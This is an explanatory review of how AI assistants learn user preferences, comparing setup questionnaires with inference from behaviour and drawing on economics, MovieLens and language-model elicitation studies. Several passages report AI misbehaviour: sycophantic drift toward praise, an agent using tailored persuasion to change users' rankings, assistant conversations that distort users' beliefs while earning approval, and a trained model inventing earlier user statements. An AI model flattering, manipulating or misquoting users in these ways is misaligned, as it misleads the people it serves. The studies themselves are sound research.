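# Asking users at setup or learning from their behaviour: how AI assistants find out what people want

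## Two ways to learn what a user wants, and how to judge them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs built on large language models that answer questions, draft text and carry out tasks. Two people who type the same request may want different things, such as a short answer or a long one, a correction or some encouragement. To personalise an assistant, or adapt its output to the individual user, developers need to know what that user prefers. One way, called setup-time elicitation, is to ask before or at first use, with a questionnaire, a few sample choices or a settings page. The other is to have the system infer preferences from what the user does over weeks and months. Recommender systems, which pick films, products or news items for each person, posed the same problem long before chatbots did, and much of the evidence comes from them.

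Both methods can fail. Users may answer setup questions hastily or describe the person they would like to be. Their behaviour provides data without any effort on their part, but they may click out of habit, tiredness or a weakness for compliments.

### Four sources and three kinds of preference

A researcher might use an assistant to improve her grant applications. She wants blunt feedback because the funder's reviewers will be blunt. But when the assistant praises a draft, she clicks the thumbs-up button and carries on, and when it lists the draft's faults, she often closes the window.

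Her developer can look in four places. The first is the sign-up questionnaire, where she ticked "direct and critical". The second is an explicit setting, a control she can change herself, such as a tone menu or a box for custom instructions. She could write "do not soften criticism" there at any time. The third is a default, the option that applies when she chooses nothing. If she never opens the menu, she gets the tone the company picked. The fourth is an inferred preference, which the system concludes from her behaviour or conversation without her having told it. Her clicks suggest she prefers praise, but an assistant that followed them would drift into sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a survey of the technical literature by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), notes that explicit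 signals are often highly informative but sparse, which is why developers so often fall back on inference.

The tick in the questionnaire is her stated preference, which is what a person says they want when asked. Her clicks give her revealed preference, which is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse wanting after thinking it over with relevant experience. On reflection, she might want blunt criticism on most days and some kindness in the week after a rejection, but neither the tick nor the clicks record this.

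Revealed preferences are appealing in practice because the data already exist. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, accepts this but asks why such preferences should have any authority over what an AI system does. They are reliable only for choices people face in real life, and are at best a weak proxy for happiness or autonomy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, extend this doubt to all preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is evidence about those things but a poor final target.

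### When choices stop showing what people want

Economists usually assume that revealed preferences match a person's true interests, which Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) call "normative preferences". In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, they accept this assumption for a child who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, but name five conditions under which it tends to fail. Normative preferences are close to reflective preferences, though a person could think hard and still be wrong about her interests. Their evidence comes mostly from American retirement saving, so it applies to assistants only by analogy.

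Passive choice is first on their list. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees had joined the retirement plan after six months when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them unless they objected. The change in enrolment method did not change how much employees wanted to save. Likewise, the developer learns very little about the grant writer's preferences from a default tone she never changed, since people put off changing defaults or read them as advice.

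Complexity delays decisions, pushes people towards simpler options and adds error. When two firms reduced enrolment to a yes or no on one ready-made package, participation rose by 10 to 22 percentage points. A settings page with a dozen controls for tone, memory and privacy can likewise lead users to avoid choosing. Comparing two long technical replies is also hard, and a user who cannot check the content may rely on surface features such as length. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models. Among answers to the same prompt, each additional standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher on a 100-point scale, and people also perceived longer answers as more factual.

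Limited personal experience matters because people learn from feedback. New credit card holders pay four times the fees that experienced ones pay, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. People saving for retirement get no such feedback until it is too late. An assistant's user gets quick feedback on some preferences and slow feedback on others. She finds out within a minute that a reply is too long, but she can't learn whether harsh comments improve her funding applications until the funder decides, and even then she can't tell what made the difference. She answers a setup questionnaire when she has the least experience.

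As an example of third-party marketing, Beshears and colleagues cite index funds that track the same shares but charge fees differing by a factor of ten, partly because of branding. An AI assistant can also persuade its users itself. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent used established persuasion techniques on people who had ranked a set of options. The share who reconsidered their rankings was 35.0% when the agent did not adapt its case to their personal context and 59.2% when it did. People in the second group felt more influenced, but their opinion of the agent barely changed. A system that counted the revised rankings as evidence of what people want would partly be measuring the effect of its own persuasion.

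The fifth condition, intertemporal choice, fits the grant writer almost exactly. Beshears and colleagues describe a person who gives half weight to everything later than the present. She considers an effort that brings 4 units of discomfort and, one period later, 6 units of benefit. While both are in the future, the plan is worth −½·4 + ½·6 = 1, so she signs up. When the moment comes, the discomfort counts in full, the plan is worth −4 + ½·6 = −1, and she backs out. If the 4 is the sting of harsh comments and the 6 is a better application, the grant writer ticks "direct and critical" in January and rewards praise in March, with no change in her outlook. (Models that split a user into an impulsive and a reflective self start from a similar conflict.) The economists do not side with the January choice, because choices alone cannot settle which of the two should count, and anyone who picks one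 is adding an ethical assumption. A person planning in advance may also underestimate how much the sting will hurt.

They still treat choices as evidence, but recommend considering several kinds of evidence together, including the choices of experienced people, self-reports, and "active decisions", where everyone must choose and there is no default. One firm told new employees to decide about the retirement plan within 30 days. About 95% did, and enrolment was between the opt-in and opt-out rates, slightly closer to the opt-out rate. They think self-reports are worth considering, but not on their own. At one company, two-thirds of the workers surveyed said they saved too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did.

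### Preferences that form while a person answers

In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic (1995) reviews two decades of experiments and argues that people often form preferences on the spot when a choice is important, complex or unfamiliar, and that how they are asked affects the preferences they form. These experiments undercut the assumption made by a developer who relies on setup answers, which is that the user already has a preference to report.

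In the best-known demonstration, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The risky bet gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Players split about evenly when choosing between them. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the risky one. Slovic's explanation is that a price is an amount of money, so people setting one start from the 79 chips and adjust down too little, whereas choosing draws their attention to the odds.

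Choosing between options also favours the attribute that gives the best reason for the choice. When people chose between two road safety programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other respondents filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the one that saved more lives. A tick-box offering "blunt" or "gentle" looks like the first kind of question, with a respectable reason for only one option. The same grant writer could give different answers with a slider, a pair of sample replies or an empty text box. Her clicks have the same problem, because a thumbs-up button is also a way of asking a question.

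The economists David Grether and Charles Plott drew up thirteen objections to the evidence for these reversals, redesigned the experiment to meet them, and still found reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That result is a reason to ask users again after a month of use. It also limits the argument, because many preferences are simple and familiar. A user knows which languages she reads, so an assistant can safely ask about them at setup. At the other extreme, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), a paper on the human ratings used to train language models, separates constructed preferences from "non-attitudes", where the person has no underlying preference for any method to find.

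The wording of setup questions also matters in practice. Before rating any answers, people in the data that Chen and colleagues analysed said how important seven broad qualities, such as being factual or creative, were to them. On average, these priorities did not predict how much weight people gave to text features designed to match the qualities. But people did give relatively higher ratings to models that other participants perceived as strong on the qualities they had prioritised. Plain requests were a better guide to how people weighed length, the feature that counted most. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings. A question such as "how long should answers be?" therefore looks more useful than one about the importance of conciseness, although the researchers have not yet tested it at setup.

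Framing also biases constructed answers in one direction, so their errors do not cancel out over many answers the way careless mistakes do. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that structured corruption of human feedback did far more damage than random corruption at the same rate.

### An illustration: noise, bias and drift

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how these errors trade off. Suppose the grant writer's reflective preference for bluntness is a point on a scale from 0 to 20. Each method's score is the expected squared distance between its estimate and that point.

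After m months, a setup answer has the error s² + d·m, where s² is the noise in the answer and d is how much the error grows each month as the user's preference drifts from what she said. The average of n behavioural signals, such as clicks, has the error b² + v/n. Averaging reduces the noise v in each signal but not the bias b that all the signals share. Suppose first that there is no drift, and that s² = 4 and v = 25, so a single click is much less informative than a single answer.

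| Number of signals | Behavioural error, b = 1 | Behavioural error, b = 2.5 | Setup error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.00 | 31.25 | 4 |
| 8 | 4.13 | 9.38 | 4 |
| 9 | 3.78 | 9.03 | 4 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 7.25 | 4 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 6.50 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 6.25 | 4 |

With the small bias, behaviour gives a better estimate than asking once the system has nine signals. Until then the system is in its cold start, the period when it has too little data on a new user to personalise well. With the larger bias, behaviour never gives the better estimate, because more data makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias.

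Drift changes that, because at d = 0.25 the setup answer's error rises from 4 to 6.25 in nine months. After that, an unlimited supply of behavioural data is more accurate, but a system with 25 signals takes thirteen months to overtake the setup answer. The comparison slightly favours behaviour, because it assumes that the average tracks her current preferences, when old clicks also go out of date. Asking her again would return the setup error to 4. The size of d depends on the subject. Xu and colleagues describe preferences about tone and reasoning style as often stable across tasks, and preferences about topics as more dependent on context.

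Constructed preferences are a reason to give the setup answer a bias, a, as well, which makes the setup error a² + s² + d·m. With a = 1.5 and no drift, this error starts at 6.25. Behaviour with the small bias now has a lower error than the setup answer from the fifth signal, and unlimited behaviour with the large bias has the same error as the setup answer on the first day.

The direction of the two biases then matters as much as their size. Suppose she overstates her appetite for criticism by 1.5 points at setup, and her clicks understate it by 2.5. If the errors are otherwise independent, a plain average of the setup answer and unlimited behavioural data has an error of 1.25, compared with 6.25 for either method alone. If both understate her appetite, averaging reduces the error only to 5. A developer can't measure a and b directly, because both are distances from a point that nobody can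 observe.

### Yardsticks

Researchers can't observe a user's reflective preference directly, so they measure proxies for it. Five proxies appear repeatedly in the evidence, and which of two systems ranks higher can depend on the proxy used.

The easiest test is how well each method predicts a person's next choice. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The agent matched 74% of a person's new choices when given their past choices, 71% when given their written instructions, and 65% when given neither. Two well-selected past choices were as useful to the agent as the instructions. The instructions did worse largely because of how people wrote them, since instructions that the AI wrote from the same past choices reached 73%. People also couldn't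 tell which method suited them. When one agent did better than the other, 56% of people picked the better one, which is not statistically different from chance.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when 50 people chose which emails they would want an AI to draft. Participants ranked urgency as their main reason, but the effort of writing the email drove their choices. Rules built on the stated reasons predicted 57.7% of choices, compared with 61.3% for rules built on behaviour and 58.9% for a rule that weighted every factor equally.

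These advantages are small, and they can disappear when the comparison is with a strong general model. Chen and colleagues ranked pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time without any information about the individual rater. Adding the best personal information raised that by 0.13 percentage points, while using a better general model raised it by 1.11. Raters did differ in their tastes, but too slightly to estimate from a median of six conversations each. The test also favours learning from behaviour because it uses people's choices to score predictions based on their other choices, so a system scores well if it predicts that the grant writer will give praise a thumbs-up.

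Satisfaction in the moment covers thumbs-up clicks and ratings given straight after a reply. Companies often consider it alongside engagement, meaning measures of use such as clicks, time spent and return visits. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received higher approval than average. Some users who had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". The raters were self-selected, but the result is enough to show that users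 can approve in the moment of something they would not stand by later.

A user's endorsement afterwards comes closest to the definition of a reflective preference. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2021) tried a way of measuring it. The study asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their choices contradicted one another under standard axioms of rational choice, and let them revise. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms. But consistent choices aren't necessarily correct, and some students may have changed an answer because the question implied that they should. Endorsement can also change over time, so *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines reflective endorsement relative to a chosen date of evaluation. The grant writer, for example, might resent the blunt comments on Monday and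 be grateful for them in June.

Regret is the negative counterpart, and it is easier to ask about. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of the word in this literature. Engineers use it for the total loss a system incurs while it learns which options work. Here it means a person's displeasure when the option they chose turns out worse than one they passed over. A single survey at the end of a study will miss much of this regret. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), people rated their regret after individual social media sessions, and about 80% of the variation was between sessions of the same person.

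Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, used regret to compare the two methods. For five days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. The chatbot had either a summary of their intake survey, a memory of their earlier sessions, or no personal information. Memory here means information about the user that an assistant keeps and uses in later conversations. Neither personalised group reported more regret about what they had shared or decided than the group whose chatbot had no personal information. People can come to regret a disclosure within five days, but they need longer to find out whether advice about a marriage was good.

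Users' willingness to keep or pay for a system gives a monetary measure of its value to them. Economists express this as consumer surplus, the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* describes a large field experiment in which personalised product rankings produced substantial gains over a plain bestseller list, though the gains were spread unevenly among customers. Paying is still a choice, so all five conditions apply to it. For example, a subscription that renews by default can continue after the user has stopped wanting it. Requiring users to choose "keep" or "drop" after some months removes much of that inertia, and by then they have used the system.

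## Short questionnaires: MovieLens sign-ups and language models that ask first

Researchers at the University of Minnesota run MovieLens, a website that recommends films by collaborative filtering. It finds the people whose ratings most resemble a user's and recommends films they liked. A new user has no ratings to compare, so the site has to get some before it can personalise its recommendations. In the early 2000s it showed new users pages of ten films until they had rated at least ten.

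This questionnaire has an advantage over the tick-box in the grant writer's sign-up form because MovieLens newcomers report on films they have already watched. The grant writer has to predict how she will take criticism she has not yet received. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between ratings and purchases. Many confirmed buyers on Amazon leave one- or two-star reviews, because people buy a product before they can form an informed opinion of it.

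### Which films to ask about

The hard part is choosing which films to ask about. *Getting to Know You* (Rashid, Albert and colleagues, 2002) illustrates the problem with two bad questions. A food recommender learns almost nothing by asking whether a user likes vanilla ice cream, because most people do, and a travel recommender learns little by asking whether she liked Burkina Faso, because she has probably never been there. Ratings of popular films may likewise reveal little, because most people like them. Films that divide their audience reveal more about a person's taste, but a new user may not have seen them.

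The researchers used entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, to gauge how much a film divides people. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of raters who gave it one to five stars, its entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. This is 0 when everybody gives the same rating and 2.32 when all five ratings are equally common. But entropy doesn't reflect how many people have seen the film. In a pilot that asked about the highest-entropy films, two users each had to look through several hundred titles to find ten they could rate.

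A better score multiplies the chance that the user has seen a film by the film's entropy, which roughly gives the expected information from showing it. With invented numbers, a film that 40% of users have seen, with an entropy of 1.5 bits, gives an expected 0.6 bits. One that 2% have seen, with an entropy of 2.2 bits, gives 0.044. In the MovieLens data, popularity dominated the product so heavily that the score picked nearly the same films as popularity alone. For the live site, the researchers therefore multiplied entropy by the logarithm of the number of ratings, which gave entropy more influence.

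They also tried a personalised strategy they call item-item. Once a newcomer has rated one film, it shows her others that people who saw that film tend to have seen too. The aim is to predict which films she has seen, whether or not she liked them.

### Effort and accuracy

Rashid and colleagues first tested the strategies on old data. They took 7,335 MovieLens users with at least 200 ratings each, hid the ratings, and "showed" each user between 30 and 90 films. If the user had rated a film, the system got that rating. It then predicted the user's remaining ratings, and the researchers measured how many stars off the predictions were on average.

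For a given number of films shown, choosing films by the product of popularity and entropy gave the most accurate predictions, with popularity alone close behind. The item-item strategy found by far the most films that users could rate, but after 57 of these ratings, the predictions were only about as accurate as after eight ratings of randomly chosen films. The researchers suggest that the strategy got stuck in clusters of similar films. A Star Trek fan who rates one film in the series gets asked about all the others, and her answers keep repeating information the system already has. So a question that is easy to answer, and informative when asked alone, can add almost nothing after a similar one.

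The live test ran for ten days with 351 new users. Those who agreed to an experimental sign-up got one of three strategies, while the rest got the site's existing method. That method put one film from a hand-made list of popular titles on each page and filled the rest of the page at random.

| Strategy | New users | Gave up | Average pages of ten films, among those who finished |
|---|---|---|---|
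| Popularity | 91 | 10 (11%) | 1.9 |
| Item-item | 92 | 10 (11%) | 2.3 |
| Log popularity × entropy | 92 | 13 (14%) | 4.0 |
| Existing method | 76 | 16 (21%) | 7.0 |

The page counts leave out people who gave up, so they probably understate the effort, especially for the existing method. The people who used the existing method had also refused to take part in an experiment, and may have been less patient. Still, the difference between two pages and seven is large, and with both of the quick strategies, more than 90% of the people who finished did so within five pages.

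Rashid and colleagues judged that choosing films by popularity struck a good balance between effort and accuracy. They tested accuracy only on the old data, because newcomers had no later ratings to check predictions against. Those data came from heavy users of a site that had always shown popular films more often, which may have favoured strategies based on popularity. The researchers did not measure satisfaction, but assumed it would rise as effort fell.

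They also noticed that the best questions for one newcomer may be bad for the site. If everyone rates popular films at sign-up, those films gather even more ratings and the site recommends them more often, while collecting little information about the rest of the catalogue. Item-item questions could instead divide users into small groups with few films in common. Their remedy for both problems is to mix in a few random titles, which takes each newcomer a little effort but benefits other users.

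### Asking about groups of films

A later version of the sign-up page required 15 ratings. GroupLens' *Onboarding new users in recommender systems*, a post by the research group behind MovieLens, reports that this usually took more than five minutes and that some people left before they reached the home page. The post describes a replacement, which Chang, Harper and Terveen published in 2015, that asks about whole groups of films.

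A clustering algorithm sorts the films into groups, and the page presents each group with three representative titles and three descriptive tags. A new user picks the groups she likes. Choosing "Disney animation", for example, takes less effort than rating "Frozen", "The Lion King" and "Bambi" separately. The site then treats her as if she had the typical ratings of experienced users who like those groups, and recommends films by its usual method.

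In an online experiment, the new process took less than half the time of the old one, and users found their first lists of recommendations more useful. Prediction accuracy fell slightly. GroupLens explains that choosing groups doesn't show how a person uses the rating scale. Some people give four stars to anything they enjoy and others give three, and the site needs ratings to tell them apart.

The old sign-up page therefore does better on prediction accuracy, and the new one does better on users' own judgement of their lists. But prediction accuracy counts it as an error if the site expects someone to give a film three stars and she gives it four, which hardly matters to a person looking for a film tonight as long as the right films are near the top of the list. The users' judgement is closer to what the sign-up page is for, although they made it before watching most of the films.

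### Question formats and unreliable answers

The group-based page suits people who recognise their taste in a category, but others may find it easier to react to examples. *Adaptive Advice*, a project page by Knijnenburg, describes a test of this with a system that recommended ways to save energy at home. In an attribute-based format, users state how much they care about features of the options, such as cost. In a case-based format, they evaluate specific options and the system infers what they care about. One might expect experts to cope better with attributes, because they know what each one involves, and novices with cases.

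Knijnenburg's first experiment, part of a line of work with Martijn Willemsen, found notable differences between experts and novices in how satisfied they were and how useful they found the system. But the effect reversed in a later experiment with updated versions of the two formats. The details of an interface may matter as much as the broad type of question, and the evidence does not support a general rule that novices should get examples.

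Answers in any format contain noise. A user who rates the same film twice, a few months apart, may well give it three stars the first time and four the second. This random variation is the s² term in the earlier model, and the system can average it out by collecting more ratings.

Averaging can't remove anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to shift towards a number they have seen. Many recommender systems show a predicted rating next to each item. Adomavicius and colleagues summarise a series of randomised experiments in which they and others secretly raised or lowered that prediction. When the prediction moved by one star on a five-star scale, users' ratings moved by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. This happened with films, television programmes, songs and jokes.

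One explanation is that people are unsure how much they liked something. They have a range of plausible ratings in mind, start from the number on the screen, and stop at the first value that seems acceptable. Uncertain memory could explain this for a film seen a year ago, but the effect also appeared when people rated a programme they had just finished watching. It persisted with real money too. When people named their own price for songs after listening to samples, an extra star in the prediction raised the amount they were willing to pay by almost 20%.

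Anchoring also makes a system seem more accurate than it is. If the system predicts a rating one star too high and the prediction pulls the user's rating up by 0.35 stars, the system records an error of only 0.65 stars, then learns from the rating it influenced. The researchers tried seven ways of displaying predictions, and none removed the bias, though graphical displays reduced it. Lists of recommended items without predicted ratings caused no detectable bias. A sign-up page can avoid the problem by asking for the user's rating before showing a prediction. Most of the experiments measured only immediate effects, so it is unclear how long the influence lasts.

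### Language models that choose their questions

MovieLens needs a catalogue of items that many people have already rated, but a language model can ask about anything in ordinary words and interpret the reply. Li and colleagues introduced this kind of free-form elicitation in 2023 with GATE (generative active task elicitation), in which a language model interviews a user to find out what she wants from a task.

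Language models can ask fluent questions more easily than useful ones. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites tests on a benchmark called PrefDisco in which leading models were told to find out a user's preferences. In 29% of attempts, the final answer suited the user less well than a generic one would have. This is partly because a task may involve dozens of possible preferences, such as detail, tone, analogies or technical vocabulary, but each user cares about only a few, so most questions draw the answer "I don't mind".

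Their own method, CAPE, relies on the fact that preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations, for example, often want worked examples too. The method has four steps:

1. Before it meets the new user, the system studies complete preference profiles from many other users and learns which preferences tend to occur together. In one version, it assumes that each user belongs to one of several hidden types, and it estimates how likely each type is to give each answer.
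2. It begins with the proportions of each type in the population and works out which question would, on average, most reduce its uncertainty about the new user's type.
3. After each answer, it updates the probability of every type by Bayes' rule. The new probability is proportional to the old probability multiplied by the chance that a user of that type would give that answer. It then returns to step 2 and picks another question.
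4. When it has used up its questions, it predicts the rest of the profile, including preferences it never asked about, and passes the whole profile to a language model that writes the reply.

### Choosing between two questions

Here is an example of step 2 with invented numbers. Suppose an assistant that edits grant applications has two equally common types of user. Learners want to become better writers, and finishers want the document done. The assistant can ask one question before it starts. It could ask whether the user wants a reason for each change, and 90% of learners and 30% of finishers would say yes. Or it could ask whether the user writes in British or American spelling, and each type would split evenly between the two.

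With two equally likely types, the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about the user's type. If it asks about reasons, 60% of users will say yes. A user who says yes has a 0.45/0.60, or 75%, chance of being a learner, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The other 40% will say no, and each of them has a 0.05/0.40, or 12.5%, chance of being a learner, which leaves 0.54 bits. The expected uncertainty after the question is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.70 bits, so the question has an information gain of 0.30 bits. The spelling question has an information gain of zero, because either answer leaves the two types equally likely.

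A simpler rule, known as uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer is hardest to predict. Under this rule, the assistant would ask about spelling, because that answer has 1 bit of uncertainty and the answer about reasons has 0.97. The advantage of choosing by information gain is that the answer helps the assistant predict other preferences. Suppose 80% of learners but only 30% of finishers want blunt criticism. Before any question, the assistant puts the chance that this user wants it at 55%. A yes to the question about reasons raises that to 67.5%, a no lowers it to about 36%, and an answer about spelling leaves it at 55%.

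The drawback is that the assistant still can't infer which spelling to use from the user's answers about anything else. A designer has to ask about such isolated preferences directly or rely on a good default, such as the language setting on the user's computer.

### What five questions added

Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense problems from PrefDisco, with 100 problems in each field and 50 simulated users per problem. For each problem, CAPE could ask five questions about any of 15 possible preferences, of which a user typically cared about two to four. The version they tested uses linear regression instead of distinct types, and for each field they used the question-selection rule that had worked better in preliminary tests. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote the final replies from the predicted profile and also judged how well they fitted the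 user. On the scale below, a generic reply scores 0 and a reply based on the user's full profile scores 100.

| Method | Medical | Maths | Social | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| CollabLLM, a model trained for interactive conversation | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 |
| Small language model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
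| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the comparison between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with a reward. CAPE averages 80.8 and reinforcement learning 68.5. But a method that gives everyone the average profile, without asking any questions, beats reinforcement learning in three of the four fields. CAPE's five questions add 4.2 to 5.8 points over that method.

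Most of the improvement over a generic reply therefore came from knowing what other people want, and asking the individual questions added less. In Chen and colleagues' data on ratings of AI answers, a better general model also helped far more than information about the individual rater. A developer may gain more from a carefully chosen default than from a short questionnaire. Such a default still depends on elicitation, because somebody had to obtain the complete profiles that were averaged to make it.

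The researchers also tested the parts of CAPE separately. When they removed the links between preferences, so that each answer told the system about only one preference, the results stayed close to the population average however many questions it asked. When they kept the links but chose the questions at random, five questions closed 21% of the gap between the population average and full knowledge. Choosing the questions adaptively raised that to 24%, which saved about one question per user. In this test, the choice of questions mattered less than what the system inferred from the answers. In MovieLens, by contrast, the choice of films greatly affected how much effort it took to sign up, because newcomers can't rate films they haven't seen.

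Reinforcement learning did poorly partly because the model received a single score at the end of each conversation, which didn't show which questions had contributed to it. With 20 possible preferences and five questions, there are 1.86 million possible sequences to explore. The model settled on stock questions. In mathematics, it asked every user the same five. In one medical problem, it opened with the same three questions for eight users who wanted entirely different things, and in each conversation four of the five questions were about things on which the user had no strong preference. CAPE changed its next question in 39% to 62% of cases when two users gave different answers. CollabLLM did so in 28% to 44% of cases but still scored near the bottom, because it moved between generic topics such as the user's background.

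Every user in these tests was a language model given a written list of preferences. It answered briefly and truthfully, and said it had no strong preference about anything not on the list. Checks with human participants supported the realism of the benchmark's preferences and simulations, but real people are harder to ask because they sometimes form a preference while answering, or describe the person they would like to be. The simulated users did neither. CAPE also learned which preferences go together from profiles in the same benchmark, and real people's preferences may not go together so predictably.

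Simulated users can also be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues used a more talkative one, the reinforcement-learning model began to invent earlier statements by the user, and the simulated user accepted them, although a real person would probably have objected.

### Choosing among sample replies

A questionnaire can also have users choose between examples instead of describing their preferences. In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) give every user the same set of questions, each with several ready-made replies, and ask her to pick the reply she likes best. They argue that people often struggle to put their criteria into words. The grant writer may not know whether she is a "direct and critical" person, but she can compare three sets of comments on the same paragraph.

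To turn these choices into a profile, a language model first reads the whole questionnaire and names the main ways the replies differ, such as humour or technical depth. The researchers used 20 of these features. A smaller model then scores every reply from 1 to 5 on each feature. Finally, the system finds the weights that best explain the user's choices. The value of a reply to her is R = Σ λ_f·φ_f, where φ_f is the reply's score on feature f and λ_f is the weight she gives to that feature. The probability that she picks a reply is e^R for that reply divided by the sum of e^R over all the replies on offer.

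If her weight on humour is −0.5, for instance, and two replies differ only in that one is two points funnier, she is e^−1, or 0.37, times as likely to pick the funnier one as the other. At this stage the system has to learn only her weights, so it can manage with little data. It then uses them to rank new replies and to fine-tune a language model, which could run on her device so that her answers never leave it.

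The method elicits preferences at setup, but it relies on users' choices as evidence and has some of the weaknesses of that evidence, such as the preference for length in Chen and colleagues' data. A user who picks long samples because they seem more factual will get an assistant that writes at length, even if she would not want that on reflection.

Answering a fixed questionnaire also takes a lot of effort. For one of their two tests, Thonet and colleagues used 100 open-ended questions with four replies each, and learned each user's weights from half of them. A real user would have to read 200 replies to provide that much data, and some MovieLens newcomers gave up at 15 films. In this test, GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, chose the replies on behalf of eight invented users, one for each combination of three traits: expert or child-friendly, detailed or concise, and humorous or impersonal.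 FaST performed best overall among the methods the researchers compared. But GPT-4o had also written the replies and named the features, so the features may fit its choices better than they would fit a person's.

### Preferences that stay hidden

CAPE works from a list of possible preferences and FaST from a list of features, but an assistant in ordinary conversation has no such list. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models discover preferences that a user has not mentioned. GPT-4o played the user, who asked for advice in one of five areas and withheld one to three preferences. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one at a time, and wrote a full reply after each answer. It succeeded if a judge, also GPT-4o, decided that the reply met every preference.

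Averaged over the four models and five topics, the success rate was 82% with one hidden preference, 67% with two and 62% with three. GPT-4o-mini's results varied by topic. Its success rate for restaurant recommendations fell from 90% to 40% with a second preference and stayed at 40% with a third. For medical care, it succeeded in at least 93% of cases whether there were one, two or three preferences, and for personal finance it did slightly better with three than with one.

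Part of the decline follows from the all-or-nothing scoring. If an assistant has an 82% chance of meeting each preference, independently of the others, it will meet two of them 67% of the time and three 55% of the time. The observed results are no worse than that, so they are not evidence that each preference gets harder to find when there are more of them. The strict score may still be the relevant one for a user, because a restaurant that serves mild food but is far above her budget is a bad recommendation.

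The order of the questions also mattered. In one conversation, a traveller to Mumbai avoided spicy food. GPT-4o-mini asked about cuisines, then restaurant style, and found this out with its third question, about dietary restrictions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, asked about Indian cuisine, regions of India, dishes from one region and then festivals, and reached dietary restrictions only at the fifth question. Like the item-item strategy on MovieLens, it kept asking about a narrow subject it had already covered.

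In a separate test based on the game Twenty Questions, GPT-4o-mini identified 93% of hidden fruits when it knew that the object was a fruit, and 20% when it did not. An assistant with a predefined list of the kinds of preference that matter for a task has a similar advantage.

In the most common errors that Tsaknakis and colleagues recorded, the assistant had already learned a preference but later contradicted it or applied it only in part. Better questions would not fix these errors. The models tested were small and are now old, and newer ones may keep track of a conversation more reliably. The scores are also uncertain. GPT-4o was the judge, and three other language models that reviewed its work rated it as following its instructions in only 74% of conversations.

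### At sign-up or at the start of a task

MovieLens and FaST ask when a person starts using a system and apply the answers to everything that follows. CAPE and the assistants in the hidden-preference tests ask at the start of a particular task. Results from one kind of questioning do not directly apply to the other.

Bose and colleagues removed from their data any preference that appeared in 10% or more of the tasks, to focus on task-specific ones. The preferences they removed are the natural candidates for a sign-up form. Their opening example, which contains one of them, has a physical therapist and a patient who both ask how to treat lower back pain and need very different answers. The therapist could state her profession once, when she opens the account, and the assistant would not need to ask again before each medical question.

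Other preferences vary too much from task to task for a general question to capture. The same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology, and a question about "level of detail" would miss the difference. So the cold start can return even after years of use, whenever someone brings a kind of task that her earlier conversations do not cover.

Timing also affects the quality of the answers. At sign-up, the grant writer has to imagine how she will use the assistant, but by the start of a task she has a draft and a deadline and can say what she needs for that task. The drawback is that she has to answer questions every time. Five questions before each of four tasks a day add up to a hundred in a five-day week, as many as in FaST's whole set of open-ended questions. An assistant that remembers her answers can ask fewer questions later, if it can tell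 which answers still apply.

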